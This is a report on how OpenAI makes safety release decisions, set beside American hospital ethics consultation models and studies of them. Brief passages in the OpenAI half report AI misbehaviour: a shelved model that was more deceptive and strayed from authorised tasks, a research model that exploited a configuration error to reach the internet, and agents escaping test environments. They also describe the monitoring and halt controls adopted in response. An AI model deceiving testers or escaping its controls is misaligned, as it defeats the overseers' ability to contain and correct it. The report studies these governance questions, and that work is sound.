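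The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models became Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had crossed that threshold. The old framework requires OpenAI to halt further development in this situation until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The September announcement includes a section on the safeguards such models require, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that this satisfied the requirement, since nothing obliges it to put the standard in the framework itself. Still, the company set the standard for its most dangerous model at about the time it needed to meet it. Anthropic drew a similar complaint when it changed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

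Altman also has the final word on changes to the framework, because they go through the same process as releases, in which the SAG recommends and the leadership decides. Anthropic's officers, by contrast, need their board's approval to change their policy. OpenAI did announce in 2024 that the SSC would approve an "integrated safety and security framework", which may or may not be this one.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out part of the new approach in draft. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. If OpenAI adopts this rule, the chief executive will face a formal decision much earlier,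 when stopping costs the company less because it hasn't yet announced a product.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The chief executive was originally a member of the committee that oversees his safety decisions. In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed the SSC, led by board chairman Bret Taylor, with the directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Five senior technical and policy staff also joined, so six of the nine original members worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman and his subordinates were helping to judge their own work in its first job, a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

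As a result of the review, the SSC became an independent committee of the board in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). None of its four members was an employee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined the board in June. The committee and the full board would oversee launches, and the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

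In October 2025, OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must by law consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The SSC stayed with the Foundation, and its remit covers all of OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the reorganisation plans for a year, and the conditions set by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, gave the committee its clearest power so far. It can require additional safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

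So the SSC can block a release as well as help to reverse one, which is a broader power than Anthropic's LTBT has. But the LTBT has no money at stake, whereas the OpenAI Foundation holds a large share of OpenAI. A release that makes OpenAI more valuable gives the Foundation more to spend on causes its directors presumably care about, which could influence their decisions even if they aren't greedy. Taylor also chairs both boards, so the Foundation is not very independent of the company.

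How well the committee can use its power depends on what it knows. The company's leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it receives regular reports on the technical assessments and on what happens after release. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can also demand reports from the leaders. Most of its information comes through the people it oversees. The exceptions are its regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams and its chair's right, under an agreement with California, to observe the company's board meetings.

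Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, should make the committee harder to mislead, because he is better placed than most directors to tell whether a test was too easy. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the now standard method of training models on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has tested advanced models for the US government and was once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The OpenAI Foundation says he will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

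Christiano's appointment also shows how hard it is to find people who are both expert and independent. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models, and will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His recusal protects the government's impartiality but deprives the office of his advice on the subject he knows best.

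Little is public about how the SSC has used its powers. It completed the 90-day review, and OpenAI adopted its recommendations in five areas. It also reviewed the safety criteria and test results for the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI released in preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI announced the independent committee four days later, so much of that review probably took place while Altman was still a member. OpenAI has not announced any release that the SSC delayed, blocked or reversed. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it ever had, citing confidentiality.

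That silence could mean that the committee never objects to anything, or that it is effective because the company expects its objections and fixes problems before it meets. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which by publishing, say once a year, how many releases the SSC had examined and how many it had changed.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

Before OpenAI had the SAG or the SSC, it had the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee with Microsoft, its largest investor. The two companies were supposed to get this committee's approval before releasing a powerful new model to the public. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without that approval.

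Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the story public in June 2024 when he told it to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some of the results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, reports that OpenAI's independent directors had learned of the missing approval by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Management had not mentioned it during the meeting, which had lasted for hours.

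The body that should have judged this release never saw it, so nobody properly recommended it. Microsoft made the decision, but the person who made it has not been publicly identified. It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew in advance and whether anyone faced consequences. The test was small, and there is no evidence that it did serious harm.

The case is awkward for supporters of binding committees. The Deployment Safety Board formally had more power than the SAG has now, but it could not use that power on a test it did not know about. One accountable officer would not have solved this either, without some way of noticing that Microsoft had gone ahead. A technical control might have helped, such as keeping the model's weights where nobody could connect them to a public product without a recorded approval.

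### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

Astra was a much harder test of the present arrangement, because OpenAI had never before considered a model Critical. In early August 2026 the company told Axios that it was pausing some work because of what the model might be able to do. By 18 August it had paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity research also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

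Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring increases the computing power needed by about 20%. It covers all use of Astra with tools, and all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model. A chief executive who cared only about speed would not have accepted this, so the case counts against the idea that a single decision-maker with commercial duties will always choose the fastest option.

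It is much less clear how OpenAI decided to release the model. Under Appendix B, the SAG should have reviewed the capabilities and safeguards and made a recommendation, and Altman or his delegate should have decided. OpenAI has announced the results as the company's judgment ("we now believe"), which doesn't show whether the advisers agreed with one another or with Altman. The SSC's part is even less clear. It had the power to halt the release and was presumably briefed on the first Critical model, but no first-hand account of what it was told or concluded seems to be public.

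Such an account would be most useful for this release. If the SSC examined the safeguards closely and was satisfied, OpenAI could say so without helping attackers, as it did for o1, a far less dangerous model.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, whom Reuters described as the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times* also covered the decision, in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

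OpenAI was under unusual pressure that week. It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and it did not resume until 1 October. It still released two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra, and in November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Shelving one model therefore caused a delay of some weeks and some embarrassment, but OpenAI kept its place in the market.

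OpenAI later explained that it held back models, including this one, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). Jain explained the decision in public but did not necessarily make it. The SAG may have recommended against release, or the safety staff may have withdrawn the model before the SAG considered it. Altman had the authority to decide and presumably at least agreed. Nothing public shows whether the SSC intervened.

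We would understand the arrangement much better if we knew the answer. If the safety staff objected and Altman gave way, then OpenAI's advisers have real influence even though their advice isn't binding. If the SSC had to insist, the advisers have less influence than they appear to, and the board committee has more. If Altman was the most cautious person involved, the good result depended on his character and the circumstances of that week, and another chief executive might have released the model.

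### The people who prepare the advice

A chief executive who relies on advice needs advisers who are free to disagree with him. OpenAI made several changes in 2026 that critics thought would make disagreeing harder.

In July Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, announced that he was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes his departure as the latest in a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams. OpenAI replaced him with an executive who covers both research and safety, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. DoNews' *OpenAI安全负责人海德克离职，安全团队并入研究体系*, an automatically generated item, identifies the executive as Mia Glaese, until then a vice president for research. In a memo, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the change was meant to bring the safety and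 research teams together, according to 界面新闻's *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (2026).

A reasonable argument for the merger is that safety staff who sit apart from the researchers often hear about a problem late, when the model is nearly finished and the only remaining choice is whether to delay it. Inside the research organisation, they can influence how the model is trained. But one executive may now settle a disagreement between the two sides before the SAG or the chief executive hears of it. Anthropic accepted a similar conflict of interest when it gave the post of RSO to founders who were also building the models. Because the RSO approves releases, the conflict affects the decision itself at Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI it affects the advice.

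The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. The company denied this and maintained that the team remained, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to do the testing and forecasting on which the framework depends, so disbanding it would affect the evidence the SAG receives even if the SAG itself stayed the same. Outsiders can't tell from the two statements which is right, and both would be partly true if OpenAI had moved some members elsewhere and kept the team's name.

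Then, in October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, responded with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council. They deny leaking information to the press or working with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed. One of them had been able to see an executive's email. They say the executive had granted her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. This is the employees' account, and nobody outside the company can check much of it.

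Korbak and colleagues also write that staff no longer know what conduct could get them dismissed, and that people who are afraid will stop raising concerns. This wider argument doesn't depend on who was right about the dismissals. If this is true, it weakens the SSC in particular. The committee meets the safety teams so that it doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's account, and those meetings are of little use if staff feel they must be careful about what they say. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, but a formal channel is a poor substitute for staff talking freely.

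The letter also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees. OpenAI responded on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. So OpenAI met the request in part, a month after Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR.

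### Who was answerable for the Hugging Face incident

The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in the framework, because it did not follow from a decision to release anything. OpenAI wrote its rules mainly for deployments, when a model goes into use inside or outside the company. The rules apply to a model still under development only if the company's forecasts suggest that it could already pose a severe risk, so they protect least against a model whose risk OpenAI has underestimated.

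Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had not been running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has not publicly named the person who decided that the model could run unmonitored, or explained whether the SAG had a chance to object. Giving one person the final say over releases did not make any one person answerable here, because the important decision came long before any release and probably looked routine at the time. California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments.

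The November rules close part of the gap. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review before employee use matters because the model then gains access to the internet and the company's own systems. EconoTimes also reports that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. In an emergency, how quickly someone gives that instruction therefore matters more than how quickly the system carries it out.

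OpenAI has been vaguer about who conducts the reviews. The SAG *may* check the decisions at each stage and the SSC oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the SAG doesn't check a decision, the same research and safety organisation that wants the model to advance could conduct the review.

The SAG did gain one power that doesn't depend on the chief executive accepting its advice. Any employee can now propose that OpenAI make a safety incident public, and if people inside the company disagree, the SAG decides, 日本時事新聞 reports. This power is modest because it covers only what has already gone wrong. But it could affect later releases, because an executive has more reason to listen to the SAG beforehand if they know it can publish the result of a bad decision. OpenAI's leadership still chooses the group's members every year.

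## Hospital ethics services: one consultant, a small team or a full committee

Ethics consultants in American hospitals have about as much formal power as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG): they recommend, and somebody else decides. Hospitals began setting up ethics committees in large numbers in the 1980s. In 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, started requiring them to have some way of dealing with ethical concerns, according to American Medical News (2008). Hospitals have settled on three ways of handling individual cases:

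- In the *individual consultant model*, one person handles a request from start to finish.
- In the *small team model*, a few people, often three or four, share the work.
- In the *full committee model*, the hospital's whole ethics committee discusses the case. The encyclopedia article *Ethics Committees and Ethics Consultation* lists the usual members, who come from medicine, nursing, social work, law, pastoral care and administration.

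Committees also write hospital policy and teach staff, so a hospital can keep its committee and still send individual cases to one consultant.

### One request, handled three ways

Suppose an 81-year-old woman has been unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks after a stroke. Her doctors believe she will not recover and want to stop life support. Her daughter, who speaks for her, wants it to continue. A nurse who has watched the arguments get worse asks for an ethics consultation.

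A nurse can usually request an ethics consultation without the doctors' agreement. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, found that every active service accepts requests from anyone involved in a case, and that only 2.4% require the attending physician's permission.

If a hospital uses individual consultants, the call goes to whoever is on duty. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the field's professional society, circulated a draft of *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed* for comment in 2024. The draft suggests responding within one business day, or on the same day if the matter is urgent. Some services are faster. The health region of Lleida, in Spain, introduced consultants in 2019 because its staff needed more immediate help. Three doctors and two nurses take calls through a hospital switchboard at any hour,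 according to *The role of ethics consultants in healthcare*.

The consultant reads the patient's record, talks to the doctors and nurses, and meets privately with the daughter. Perhaps three doctors have given her three different forecasts. The consultant asks them to agree on one and explain it to her, and writes a note in the record recommending another family meeting in a week.

In a hospital that uses teams, the call might reach a physician, a social worker and a chaplain who are on duty together for the month. The physician checks the forecast while the chaplain talks to the daughter about what her mother believed. The team then compares what it has learned and writes a joint note. This process takes longer because three people must find time to meet, but the social worker may notice that the physician accepted a colleague's forecast too readily.

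A full committee might need a week to find an hour when a dozen people are free. Most of them will know the patient only from the attending physician's presentation. If the committee invites the daughter, she will face a table of strangers, many of whom work with the doctors she disagrees with. She might also find an ally, since the American Medical Association advises committees to include at least one community representative. The chair then writes up what the members agreed.

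In practice, only 63% of the services that Fox and colleagues surveyed often or always observed the patient directly, and 70% often or always spoke one-on-one with the patient or family. Only about a quarter required anyone to notify the patient or the patient's representative before a consultation, down from 59% in 2000. So in many hospitals a consultation about the mother could begin without the daughter knowing, although ASBH's draft calls for notification in all but exceptional cases.

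The doctors and the daughter may ignore the advice under any of the three models. If they can't agree, they can use the hospital's dispute procedure or, as a last resort, go to court. Texas, however, gave some hospital committees real power over such disputes. Ignoring advice is also less comfortable once it is in writing, and services record about 81% of consultations in the patient's medical record, where the next doctor will see them.

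### Two national surveys

Most of what we know about how often hospitals use each model comes from two surveys. For the first, Fox, Myers and Pearlman contacted a random sample of 600 American general hospitals in 1999 and 2000, and 87.4% responded. They published the results in 2007. For the second, Fox and colleagues drew a new sample of 600 and collected answers from March 2017 to September 2018. Of these hospitals, 462 (77.1%) took part, and 372 completed the main questionnaire. In both surveys, the person most involved in ethics work at each hospital answered for the whole service, presumably from memory.

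| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86.3% |
| Services that mainly use one consultant | 9% | 18.6% |
| Services that mainly use a small team | 68% | 65.1% |
| Services that mainly use the full committee | 23% | 16.3% |
| Case consultations per year, nationally | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8.0% |
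| Services with a formal evaluation process | 28% | 19.1% |

The share of services relying mainly on one consultant doubled, while the share using a full committee fell. The small changes in the use of teams and in advanced training could be due to chance.

Many hospitals mix the models. About a fifth of active services used all three during the year, and about two-fifths used only one. The choice depends heavily on hospital size. In hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, individual consultants handled 19% of cases on average and full committees handled 27%. In major teaching hospitals, individual consultants handled 46% and full committees 5%. A major teaching hospital that sends most of its cases to the full committee is now an outlier among its peers, according to *Survey*, a trade article on the results.

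These averages give a hospital with one case a year the same weight as a hospital with a hundred, so they understate how much individual consultants do. Fox and colleagues also published the average caseload for hospitals of each size. When the models are weighted by those caseloads, small teams account for about half of the 68,000 consultations, individual consultants for a third and full committees for 15%. This assumes that busy and quiet hospitals of the same size use the models in similar proportions. By the same arithmetic, hospitals with 400 or more beds account for 11% of services but nearly half of all consultations.

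The median ethics service did three consultations a year in both surveys, and 14% of services had done none in the year before the second survey. A hospital with three cases a year can't keep a full-time consultant busy or give anyone much practice, so it makes sense that the individual model grew mainly in large hospitals. AI developers make about as many major release decisions as a small hospital has ethics cases, but they can afford to hire whomever they like.

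Most people who give this advice are not professional ethicists. In the second survey, 24% were physicians and 23% were nurses, followed by social workers, chaplains and administrators. The hospitals' respondents described only 2% as ethicists or bioethicists. About 40% had learned the work under the formal supervision of an experienced colleague, and about 41% without such supervision.

### The argument between consultants and committees

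Supporters of the different models began arguing well before the first survey. In 1989 the physician John La Puma and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published *Ethics Consultants and Ethics Committees*, which argued for consultants with clinical skills who could help at the bedside. *An Ethics Consultation Service in a Teaching Hospital* (La Puma, Stocking and colleagues, 1988) evaluates one such service, in which a physician-ethicist interviewed and examined patients, talked to their families and wrote a formal note in the medical record.

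Examining the patient matters because ethical disagreements often depend on medical ones. If the woman on the ventilator has a 20% chance of waking up, her daughter's position is much stronger than if the chance is 1%. A consultant who is also a doctor can question the forecast, whereas a committee mostly has to trust the doctor who presents the case. A single consultant can also be asked to explain advice that turns out badly, while a committee may spread the blame.

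Judith Wilson Ross defended the committee in *Case consultation* (1990). Her references include Christopher Lasch's *The Culture of Narcissism*, which attacks, among other things, people's growing dependence on experts. The worry applies well to ethics, because if a specialist examines the patient and delivers an answer, doctors and families may stop treating the decision as their own. A physician-consultant has also had the same training as the doctors in the dispute and may share their view of when treatment has become pointless. A chaplain or a community representative is more likely to ask what a patient's daughter thinks her mother would gain from another month.

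Ross also cited Bernard Lo's *Behind Closed Doors* (1987), a well-known warning about committees. Lo, a physician, worried that committees might leave out patients and families and agree too easily because members don't want to disagree with one another. So both models can favour the doctors, either because the consultant thinks like them or because the committee depends on them for information.

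Small teams are a compromise between a single consultant and a full committee. Swenson and Miller added them to the comparison in 1992, in *Ethics Case Review in Health Care Institutions*. A team of three is small enough to visit a patient but large enough for its members to disagree. The popularity of teams in both surveys suggests that many hospitals find these advantages persuasive, though some may use teams only because no single employee knows enough to work alone.

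In 2004 Martin Smith and colleagues suggested criteria for choosing a method to suit each case. ASBH cites their paper in its draft when discussing whether to bring everyone together for a formal meeting. A meeting is especially useful when many people are involved, when they misunderstand one another, or when the patient's side doubts that anyone has represented its views properly. But meetings are slow to arrange and can intimidate families, and consultants who haven't gathered the facts beforehand can't easily check what people tell them. ASBH therefore recommends collecting the information before deciding whether to hold a meeting.

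This approach would suit the stroke case. One consultant could find out within a day whether the doctors agree on the prognosis. If they do, and the daughter still objects, a meeting with more people might be worth the wait.

### The society drops the full committee

ASBH accepted all three models in the second edition of its standards, in 2011. In the draft of the third edition, it stopped supporting the use of full committees for ordinary case consultation. It said some hospitals had relied on "the sheer number of people involved" to make up for a lack of competence. It also said that committees could not respond in time and that large meetings lacked the intimacy most of these conversations need.

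The draft still leaves committees two jobs in difficult cases. A consultant or team facing a new kind of problem, on which the literature offers little guidance, can ask the committee for advice before making a recommendation. When law or policy requires a separate body to review a decision, for example about a patient who has nobody to speak for them, the committee can do so if its members are experienced and diverse enough. ASBH regards this review as adjudication rather than consultation.

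ASBH has since published the third edition, and some large organisations already work this way. At the hospital system Sutter Health, trained ethicists carry out most consultations, while committees handle certain types of complex case and work on policy, according to ASBH's *Use Case*, an article promoting the new standards.

This is serious criticism of large committees from people who know the work well, but none of the three reasons is evidence that patients did worse when a full committee advised on their care. The complaint about speed would also matter less before the release of an AI model that takes months to build. The complaint about competence applies more easily to AI developers, because adding directors to a board committee doesn't help it judge a biology test if none of them understands biology.

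Independence gets surprisingly little attention in this dispute. The hospital usually employs both the consultant and most committee members, so either might hesitate to criticise a powerful department. In its draft, ASBH asks consultants to act with integrity "even when doing so poses risk", which is hard for someone whose manager may dislike the result. It also describes services that several hospitals share, or that operate independently, and notes that these can protect against bias within an institution. A hospital could get that protection from one outside consultant or several.

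### What a consultant is supposed to know

ASBH's draft contains long tables of what consultants should know, including ethical theory, consent, end-of-life care, organ donation, health law, common illnesses, the hospital's own policies and the beliefs of the local population. Consultants also need practical skills, such as identifying what a disagreement is really about, running a tense meeting and fairly representing views they don't share.

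The draft defines *basic* knowledge as a general understanding of a subject and *advanced* knowledge as a thorough, detailed grasp of it. It divides skills the same way. A person with basic skill can list the ethically acceptable options in a case, while a person with advanced skill can also weigh them and explain the reasons for each.

The requirements for a team and a lone consultant follow from this:

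- Every member of a team must have at least a basic level in every subject and skill.
- For each subject and skill, at least one member must have an advanced level.
- A consultant who works alone must have an advanced level in all of them.

For law and professional guidelines, the draft requires advanced knowledge only of the parts relevant to the case. A team advising on the stroke patient needs someone who knows in detail who may legally speak for an unconscious adult, but it doesn't need an expert on the rights of teenagers.

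These rules make a lone consultant expensive, and ASBH acknowledges that many institutions can't afford one who meets the standard. They are also a reason not to form a team from whoever is free, because such a team may have three people who know the law and nobody who can calm an angry family. A committee can have the same gap when attendance varies.

By this standard, a single safety officer at an AI company would need advanced knowledge of biological weapons, cybersecurity, automated research and how models can deceive their testers. Probably nobody has advanced knowledge of all four. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) relies on other specialists' work, so the arrangement is closer to a hospital team in which one person signs the note.

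### Whether anyone is an expert in right and wrong

A consultant can know all of this and still have no special ability to tell what is right. Calling an ethics consultant an expert can mean that the consultant knows the law, the arguments and what has happened in similar cases, or that the consultant's moral judgment is better than other people's. In the second case, the daughter would have a reason to accept that judgment even if she didn't follow the argument.

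ASBH mostly limits itself to the modest claim. It calls its approach *ethics facilitation*, which means helping the people involved understand one another and reach a decision within accepted ethical and legal limits. Consultants may recommend against something clearly unethical, and in fairly simple cases they may conclude that only one option is acceptable. If several are acceptable, they should be careful about recommending one and should not impose their own values.

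In practice, ethics services seem more directive than this. Fox and colleagues found that services recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases and described a range of acceptable actions in another 50%. Some of the single recommendations may have been about procedure, such as calling a relative, or about simple cases. But it would be surprising if nearly half of the disputes that reach an ethics service had only one acceptable answer.

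Frush and Curlin (2026), in *Who am I to Say?*, object that ethics consultants now work as "proceduralists negotiating conflicts" and argue for training them to give directive advice. They believe the profession has given up practical moral reasoning for the sake of reliability, reproducibility and patient autonomy. A doctor who asks for help at two in the morning may want to hear what a wise person would do, and may feel that a list of four permissible options evades the question.

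Other critics doubt that anyone has the authority to give such advice. The essay *An Introduction* argues that in secular hospitals, the consultant's "ethics" is simply whatever is established in law and acceptable public policy. It also questions on whose behalf ASBH wrote the 2011 standards, since only 60 of its roughly 1,600 members had commented on them.

The modest claim withstands this criticism better than the ambitious one. A consultant who knows that the law makes the daughter her mother's representative, and that the doctors needn't offer a treatment with no medical purpose, can help both sides without being morally wiser than either. A consultant who tells the daughter that three more weeks of life are not worth having needs a different kind of authority. If moral expertise of that kind exists, experienced consultants should agree with one another fairly often. Researchers have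 tested this by giving them identical cases.

Safety decisions at AI companies also mix technical and moral questions. An expert's answer deserves more weight than a layperson's on whether a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. But whether the benefits justify the remaining risk is partly a moral question, which expertise in filters doesn't settle.

### Certification and training

ASBH first tried to assess consultants through a portfolio of their work, in a pilot that Fox and colleagues list among the efforts to improve the field. It later introduced a certification programme with a multiple-choice examination. Such an examination can test whether a candidate knows who may consent for an unconscious patient or what a consultant should do before a family meeting, but it is a poor test of whether the candidate would notice that a relative had stopped listening.

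Simulation is better suited to that. *Meeting our students where they are* describes a certificate course for members of hospital ethics committees in which students run a mock consultation with paid actors playing relatives in conflict. The evidence for the course comes from a survey of former students, who can say whether they found it useful but not whether they now give better advice.

Longer training, in the form of fellowships, varies a great deal. Fox and Wasserman, in *Clinical ethics fellowship programs in the U.S. and Canada*, found that the number of consultations each fellow performed ranged from none to 450, and that fewer than half of the programmes met an existing set of fellowship standards. A hospital therefore can't assume that someone who completed a fellowship has performed a consultation.

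Requiring hospitals to have ethics committees doesn't guarantee that the members are trained. Israeli law requires these committees, but *From statutory mandate to institutional integration* reports that more than half of them include people without official ethics training.

Training probably helps, since an untrained adviser might not know the law or might let the loudest person dominate a meeting, but the evidence for this is thin. The medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck quotes Jennifer Walter, who heads medical ethics at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, as saying that expert consensus supports many of ASBH's standards but most lack empirical support. Walter thinks following more of them might bring modest improvements.

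Services could help by checking their own results, but fewer did so in 2018 than in 2000. Among the 19% with a formal process for this, a quarter relied entirely on members reviewing and discussing their own past cases, and only 14% mentioned a review by an outside ethics expert. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators in this year, so they do better than most hospitals on outside review.

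### Whether consultation helps patients

Researchers have tried to measure the results of ethics consultations but don't agree on what a good result is. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, searched for every study that reported an outcome and found 48. Of these, 31 measured some form of quality, 23 the process and 19 clinical results. Few used a validated tool, and the studies differed widely in who gave the advice and how.

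Many of the studies relied on opinions. In one from a Nashville hospital, 37 of the 88 responses came from ethicists assessing consultations they had taken part in, according to the tables in *Clinical ethics consultations*. Staff opinions are usually favourable. For example, *The VALUE Study* reports that healthcare professionals at the Gemelli hospital in Rome rated the ethics service highly. But a doctor may like a consultation because it supported the doctor's view, and the family might remember it differently.

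Studies that compare patients before and after a hospital introduces consultation are a little better. In 1998 Dowdy and colleagues reported on an intensive care unit in Richmond, Virginia, where ethicists had begun to get involved without waiting for a request. Communication improved, doctors wrote more orders not to resuscitate, and patients spent less time in the unit. Gordon Rubenfeld, a physician commenting on the study, asked what ethicists know that doctors don't. The study couldn't show whether the ethicists' knowledge made the difference, because other things may have changed in the unit over the same period, and the benefit might have come from somebody taking the time to talk.

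Schneiderman and colleagues published the best-known randomised trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2003. At several American hospitals, they studied intensive care patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values. They randomly assigned each patient to usual care or the offer of an ethics consultation. Mortality was similar in the two groups, but among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group had spent fewer days there and fewer days on ventilators. Most of the doctors, nurses and relatives who took part found the consultations helpful.

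If consultants had talked families into giving up on patients who would have recovered, more patients should have died in the consultation group. The similar death rates suggest that this didn't happen often, and that the consultations mainly shortened treatment that was not going to save the patient. That conclusion needs some caution, because comparing only the patients who died is less reliable than comparing the full groups. Random assignment made the full groups similar, but not necessarily the patients who died in each. No trial can settle whether shortening such treatment is good, which depends on people's values. The hospital may count ten fewer days on a ventilator as a success, while the daughter may have wanted those ten days with her mother. Bell and colleagues note that ethicists dispute whether reducing "non-beneficial" treatment is a proper measure of their work.

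Later trials gave mixed results. In 2014, Chen and colleagues reported favourable findings from a small randomised study in Taiwan. The same year, Andereck and colleagues reported no significant benefit from a trial in which ethicists took part in the care of long-stay intensive care patients whether or not anyone had asked for help. Perhaps consultation helps mainly when there is already a conflict to resolve. In 2019, Schildmann and colleagues reviewed the controlled studies for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. They found only a handful of trials, all in adult intensive care, and could not confidently conclude whether ethics support works.

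None of these trials randomly assigned cases to one consultant, a team or a committee. They compared consultation with usual care, so they can suggest that some advice is better than none but can't show who should give it. Comparing separate studies of each model wouldn't help much, because the hospitals, patients and measures differ as well.

The national surveys can't show whether patients do better with individual consultants or full committees. Individual consultants work mostly in large teaching hospitals, which have more people with advanced training, while full committees handle more of the cases in small hospitals. In Relias Media's *Data Show Larger-Than-Expected Market for Ethics Consultation Training*, Ellen Fox says that small hospitals' cases also tend to be less complex. In hospitals with individual consultants, better training could improve patients' outcomes and harder cases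 could worsen them, regardless of how many people handled each consultation.

Researchers could compare the three models directly, since about a fifth of active services already use all three, but the trial would have to be large. If half of all disputes handled by a committee ended in agreement within a week, researchers would need about 385 cases for each model, or roughly 1,150 in total, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60% under another model. The median hospital with at least 500 beds handles 32 cases a year, so the trial would need every case from about 36 such hospitals for a year.

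## The same case put to different ethics consultants and committees

Researchers can compare ethics advisers without enrolling a thousand patients, by giving several advisers the same written case and seeing whether their answers match. If the advice depends mostly on who is on duty, a hospital has less reason to treat it as expert knowledge, though the comparison can't show which adviser is right.

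### Seven versions of one patient

Ellen Fox, who later led the national surveys, tried this with Carol Stocking in a 1993 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They chose patients in a *persistent vegetative state*, who wake and sleep but show no sign of awareness. Such patients can live for years with a feeding tube, so someone has to decide whether to continue the feeding.

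Fox and Stocking surveyed 154 people who attended the annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, and 77% responded. Of the respondents, 81% sat on an ethics committee and 62% worked as ethics consultants, so at least 43% did both. Each read seven hypothetical cases about a patient in this state. The cases differed in what the family wanted and in the patient's *advance directive*, a record of the treatment a person would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Respondents made a recommendation for each case, described their experience, and said whether they would want life-prolonging treatment if they were the patient.

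The respondents broadly agreed on only one of the seven cases. In that case, the directive and the family both asked for treatment to stop, and 93% recommended stopping all life-prolonging treatment. Their answers to the other six varied considerably.

The case most respondents agreed on is the one least likely to reach a consultant, because the patient and the family want the same thing. Hospitals mostly need advice when there is no directive or the family disputes it. Even in the easy case, about one respondent in 14 recommended something else.

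The patient's wishes were an important influence, but no respondent followed the directive in every case. Family wishes, the law and the use of scarce resources also affected the recommendations, and a consultant could defend considering any of these. Fox and Stocking also found that respondents were influenced by whether they would want the treatment themselves. This is harder to defend, because a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on whether the person on duty would want a feeding tube, and professional standards now warn consultants against imposing their own values.

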